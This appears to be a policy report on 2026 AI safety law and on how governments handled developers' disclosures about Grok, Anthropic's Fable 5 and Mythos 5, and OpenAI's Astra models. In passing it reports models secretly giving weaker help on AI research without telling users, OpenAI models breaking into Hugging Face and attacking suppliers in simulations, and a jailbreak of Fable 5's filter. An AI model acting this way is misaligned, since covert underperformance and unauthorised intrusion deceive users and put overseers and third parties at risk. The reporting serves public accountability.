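Anthropic reportedly took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $127,000 a minute. At that rate, it would take in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, in just under eight minutes. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each law.

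| Law | Position in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in Anthropic's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act | Commission able to fine since August 2026 | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 11 days |

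Because the maximum penalty is fixed, it is also heaviest, relative to sales, for the smallest companies it covers. When Gallagher criticised the penalty earlier in 2026, Anthropic's sales were approaching a rate of $20 billion a year, so the $1 million maximum equalled about 26 minutes of sales. For a developer that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million a year, it equals more than 17 hours of sales.

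Suppose a developer has a new model that would raise its sales by 1%, but following its own framework would delay the release by a week. At Anthropic's size, the delay would cost almost $13 million in sales. If the developer released the model anyway and had a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty would be $250,000. Under the $10 million maximum in the earlier draft, it would have been $2.5 million, still less than the lost sales. The penalty might exceed the lost sales if a court counted each day or each user as a separate violation.

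A developer that breaks its safety policy risks more than a fine. An official finding of the breach would help injured people who sued, and it could lower a listed company's share price and lead investors to sue. An investigation also takes up executives' time and can expose documents the company would prefer to keep private. These consequences may deter a developer more than a $1 million fine does, but they depend on somebody starting a case.

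### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, nobody had announced an enforcement action under SB 53. The best-known allegation was the Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", Fortune (2026) reported. California had not announced a decision that OpenAI had complied, either, though Attorney General Rob Bonta may have looked into the complaint privately. When his office announced its subpoena to OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, it said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law.

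New York could not yet enforce its law. The European Commission had not announced any fines against AI developers for breaching their duties on systemic risk, though it had been able to impose them for only four months.

When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In the announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53's penalty clause offers neither remedy, which may be why he chose the older laws. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws intact, so a developer can't use compliance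 with SB 53 as a defence against claims under those laws.

The suit also shows that an official may learn little from what a developer chooses to publish. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than a few dozen redacted messages and material it had already made public, including "self-serving blog posts". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

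Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow down AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the existing law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Congress could make much of this irrelevant by overriding state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House recommended this in March 2026 without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

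From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. The figures will be anonymous and combined, so readers may learn how many critical incidents developers reported in 2026, but not which companies reported them.

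## How governments have acted on developers' disclosures

Governments can accept a developer's safety announcement as true, check it, or use it against the company. They had to choose on three major occasions in 2026, involving xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Grok and the announced fix

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs and share the results on X, a social network that xAI's owner also controls. X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* reports that on 14 January X's safety account posted that the company had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing.

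X also announced that it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted in V2 Radio's *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'*. The promise covered Grok's account on X and the version built into X, but didn't mention the separate Grok app and website.

British politicians welcomed the post at once. A source in the prime minister's office called it a vindication of Keir Starmer, who had condemned Grok that day. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, welcomed the changes but wanted Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, to establish the facts "fully and robustly", according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*.

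Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January, given it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" in an update to its announcement of the investigation. It said it still wanted to know what had gone wrong and what X was doing to fix it, and it then took two steps to find out.

First, Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. It explained that companies must answer these accurately and completely, and can expect a fine if they don't. A false post about a safeguard carries no such penalty in itself, so the requests turned a voluntary statement into something closer to a filing. Second, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok themselves, using accounts and devices managed by Ofcom. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) dates these tests to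 February and March.

Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images, even when users said that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom also discovered that, in some conditions, accounts with no proof of age could get past X's age checks and see pornography. X had not announced this problem but fixed it after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of the case without making a finding.

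The rest of the investigation was still open in October. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom's official page on the case, does not say whether the January measures worked. If Ofcom decides that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the Online Safety Act does not let Ofcom investigate how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images, so neither the investigation nor X's promise covers this.

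Ofcom relied more on X's own reporting in a separate matter. In May it accepted commitments from X to deal faster with reports of illegal hate and terrorist content, which Ofcom (2026) called "a step forward". X reports its own performance every quarter, and its first report showed that it had met the targets for speed. In October, Ofcom said it was still concerned. An outsider has to judge whether a company made the right decision about a post, even when the company's figures show how quickly it reviewed that post.

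Other authorities also kept their cases open after X's post. The European Commission said it would assess whether the changes protected people in the EU, and on 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of its questions was whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features, which later changes couldn't settle. California Attorney General Bonta opened an inquiry on the day of X's post and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that Britain's privacy regulator started an investigation too.

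The countries that had blocked Grok came closest to taking the company's word. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it around 10 January, and the Philippines followed within a week. All three restored access by early February, after X or xAI assured them that new safeguards were in place or on the way. Indonesia acted on a letter from X and warned that it would block Grok again if it found further violations. Restoring access required less trust than it might seem, because these governments could quickly and easily renew a block, even though they would have had trouble investigating a company on another continent.

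### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters against hacking requests, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

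Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. But Lutnick "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

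The letter therefore doesn't show that the government relied on what Anthropic had published about its models' abilities. Officials' later explanations don't show it either:

- **Another company's finding.** An administration official said the department acted after another company claimed to have got past the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The company was Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Officials felt that Amazon's findings were "proof" enough, according to Politico's account in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*.
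- **The government's own evaluation.** Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the assessment work to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.
- **Suspected Chinese access.** Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order with a suspicion that a Chinese group had got into Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the bypass.

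Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick in June for the technical evaluations and test reports behind the decision. They also asked whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler's testimony a month later was too general to answer that question.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, came closest to using Anthropic's own words against it. He wrote on X that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he called this inconsistent for a company that presented itself as putting safety first and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. But he was defending an existing order, and he gave the bypass as the reason for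 it.

Anthropic's warnings probably still mattered indirectly. A flaw in a filter is alarming only if people believe the filter is blocking something dangerous, and Anthropic had been telling them so for months. EFF, a digital-rights group that considers the order unconstitutional retaliation, argues that Anthropic contributed to the anxiety by initially calling Mythos too dangerous to release. But officials had other reasons to believe it was dangerous. In April the UK AI Security Institute had found that an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small company network.

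The government did not accept Anthropic's description of the bypass. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Its later tests supported this, since every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Sacks answered that a bypass to a cyberweapon is serious by definition. Amazon had shown that the filter could be bypassed, but according to Anthropic's evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

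### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June he let listed organisations use Mythos 5 after finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his statement in this second letter that Anthropic "has committed to work with the U.S. government" on standards and releases. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

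By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government therefore seems to have checked the safeguards before lifting the order, but the public description of its findings comes from Anthropic itself.

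In the same post, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them about serious bypasses, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes such promises as conditions of Fable 5's return. Developers have dropped many commitments made in blog posts, but breaking these could prompt another letter from Lutnick, which gives Anthropic a much stronger reason to keep them than embarrassment would.

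### Voluntary access after June

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, ten days before the first letter. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. The order expressly avoided a licensing system.

This kind of access should reduce the government's dependence on system cards, because officials can test a model before the developer publishes anything about it. But it doesn't guarantee the developer that the government won't restrict the model after release. According to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the government before launch, and a person close to the company said it had received approval to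 release the model. The government ordered restrictions three days after the release.

The framework has also looked less voluntary since June. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On the day Lutnick relaxed the Mythos restrictions, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners, which it called a "short-term step".

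The government's power to carry out Kessler's threat is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the export-control bureau had told companies in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks this authority now. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the Anthropic order on these grounds. If a court agreed, developers would have much less reason to fear a refusal, and the framework would become voluntary again in practice.

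Anthropic said in June that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, similarly argues that export controls are a blunt tool for this, because lawmakers designed them for goods and information that cross borders, whereas Anthropic's models stay on its servers. Anthropic would benefit from a slower and more predictable procedure, but it is still hard to see how any developer could learn from the June letter what it must do to avoid receiving a similar one.

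### The British check of OpenAI's "Critical" rating

The clearest case of a public body checking a developer's own assessment involves OpenAI's ratings of its Astra models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded by the start of September that the model reached that level. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November.

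The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside a government department, tested both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build and secure. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. It built the network with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on cyber security, reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

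| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results are not proof, because Zero Energy is mostly relevant to one of the two routes to Critical, carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. It was also a single simulated network that nobody was actively defending, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

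The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. These tests are closer to the other route to OpenAI's rating, which is finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. These results don't contradict OpenAI's rating, since one route is enough.

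A developer has some reason to exaggerate a model's abilities, because businesses pay for them, and some reason to understate them, because a high rating requires expensive safeguards. AISI's testing helps check for both, but it does not help anyone judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough for a Critical model, because AISI ran the tests with those safeguards switched off (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

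AISI couldn't have stopped either release. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the launch, but published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. The results prompted the National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their defences immediately. AISI also publishes findings that don't agree with OpenAI's. In September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

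### Whether punishing candour teaches silence

Companies may disclose less if officials punish them for what they disclose, and the events of 2026 make this a reasonable worry. OpenAI announced in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and by November it faced a state lawsuit and a federal consumer-protection investigation. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that no model's safeguards were perfect, and it then lost the model for almost three weeks because of a flaw in its safeguards. It later warned investors that it might face disproportionate government scrutiny.

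Candour can also hurt a developer when no official is involved. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that the models would detect requests aimed at developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes how a large outcry led Anthropic to apologise within days and promise to make the restriction visible. A less honest company would have left out the disclosure and avoided the outcry, but users got a better policy because Anthropic had disclosed the restriction.

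The official cases are fairly weak evidence that candour gets punished, because someone outside the company usually found the problem first. Hugging Face had reported the break-in five days before OpenAI took responsibility for it. Amazon found the way past Fable 5's filters, and the public could see Grok's images on X. Staying quiet would not have helped any of these companies for long. Bonta's suit against OpenAI also covers other incidents, and any that the public knew of only because OpenAI had disclosed them would be better evidence.

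It also matters whether officials are punishing a company's disclosure or its other conduct. Bonta's complaint is about how OpenAI tested its models and whether it misled people about that testing. A company that tells the police it caused a crash may still have to pay for the damage, but that isn't a penalty for honesty. The worry about punishing disclosure is more serious if a company that reports a problem ends up worse off than one that hides it. OpenAI's Critical rating is some evidence that this doesn't always happen. The rating was about as alarming a statement as a developer can make about its own product, and no public order restricting the model followed.

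Developers have also kept publishing unflattering information since June. Anthropic described Amazon's bypass in detail and issued another risk report in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that OpenAI had faced more scrutiny since the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced the Critical rating during this period. It later retold the attack in a policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, including that its models had compromised its own research systems, and used it to argue for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. A company trying to avoid attention would be unlikely to do this. However, some recent disclosures are less voluntary than they look. Anthropic risked liability if it didn't describe its models' security incidents to investors.

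Legislators can protect honest reporting without giving up on enforcement. American aviation has done this since the 1970s. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't fine or suspend a pilot who reported an unintentional violation within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. SB 53 offers some protection by keeping incident reports confidential and excusing honest, reasonable statements, but it gives a developer no credit for reporting its own breach. Britain's approach with X instead punishes dishonesty, by making a false answer to the regulator a separate offence.

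The simplest way to test whether penalties cause silence would be to compare what developers publish with what they admit under compulsion. By the count in Bonta's complaint, OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents that it acknowledged under subpoena. A single figure is weak evidence of the effect of penalties, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving incidents out. The worry about penalties would look much better founded if a similar demand in 2028 found that OpenAI had published one in ten, and mistaken if the share had risen.

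California's yearly totals of reported incidents, due from January 2027, could provide a rougher check. If developers filed many confidential reports but published few accounts of incidents, that would suggest they were telling the state things they no longer told the public. Internal documents would be more direct evidence. An email in which a lawyer removed an incident from a system card because of what happened to OpenAI would support the argument, but if the lawyer cited trade secrets, that would point to a different cause. Anthropic already cites competition as a reason for redactions, so a drop in detail after 2026 wouldn't prove much unless investigators could also find out why it happened.
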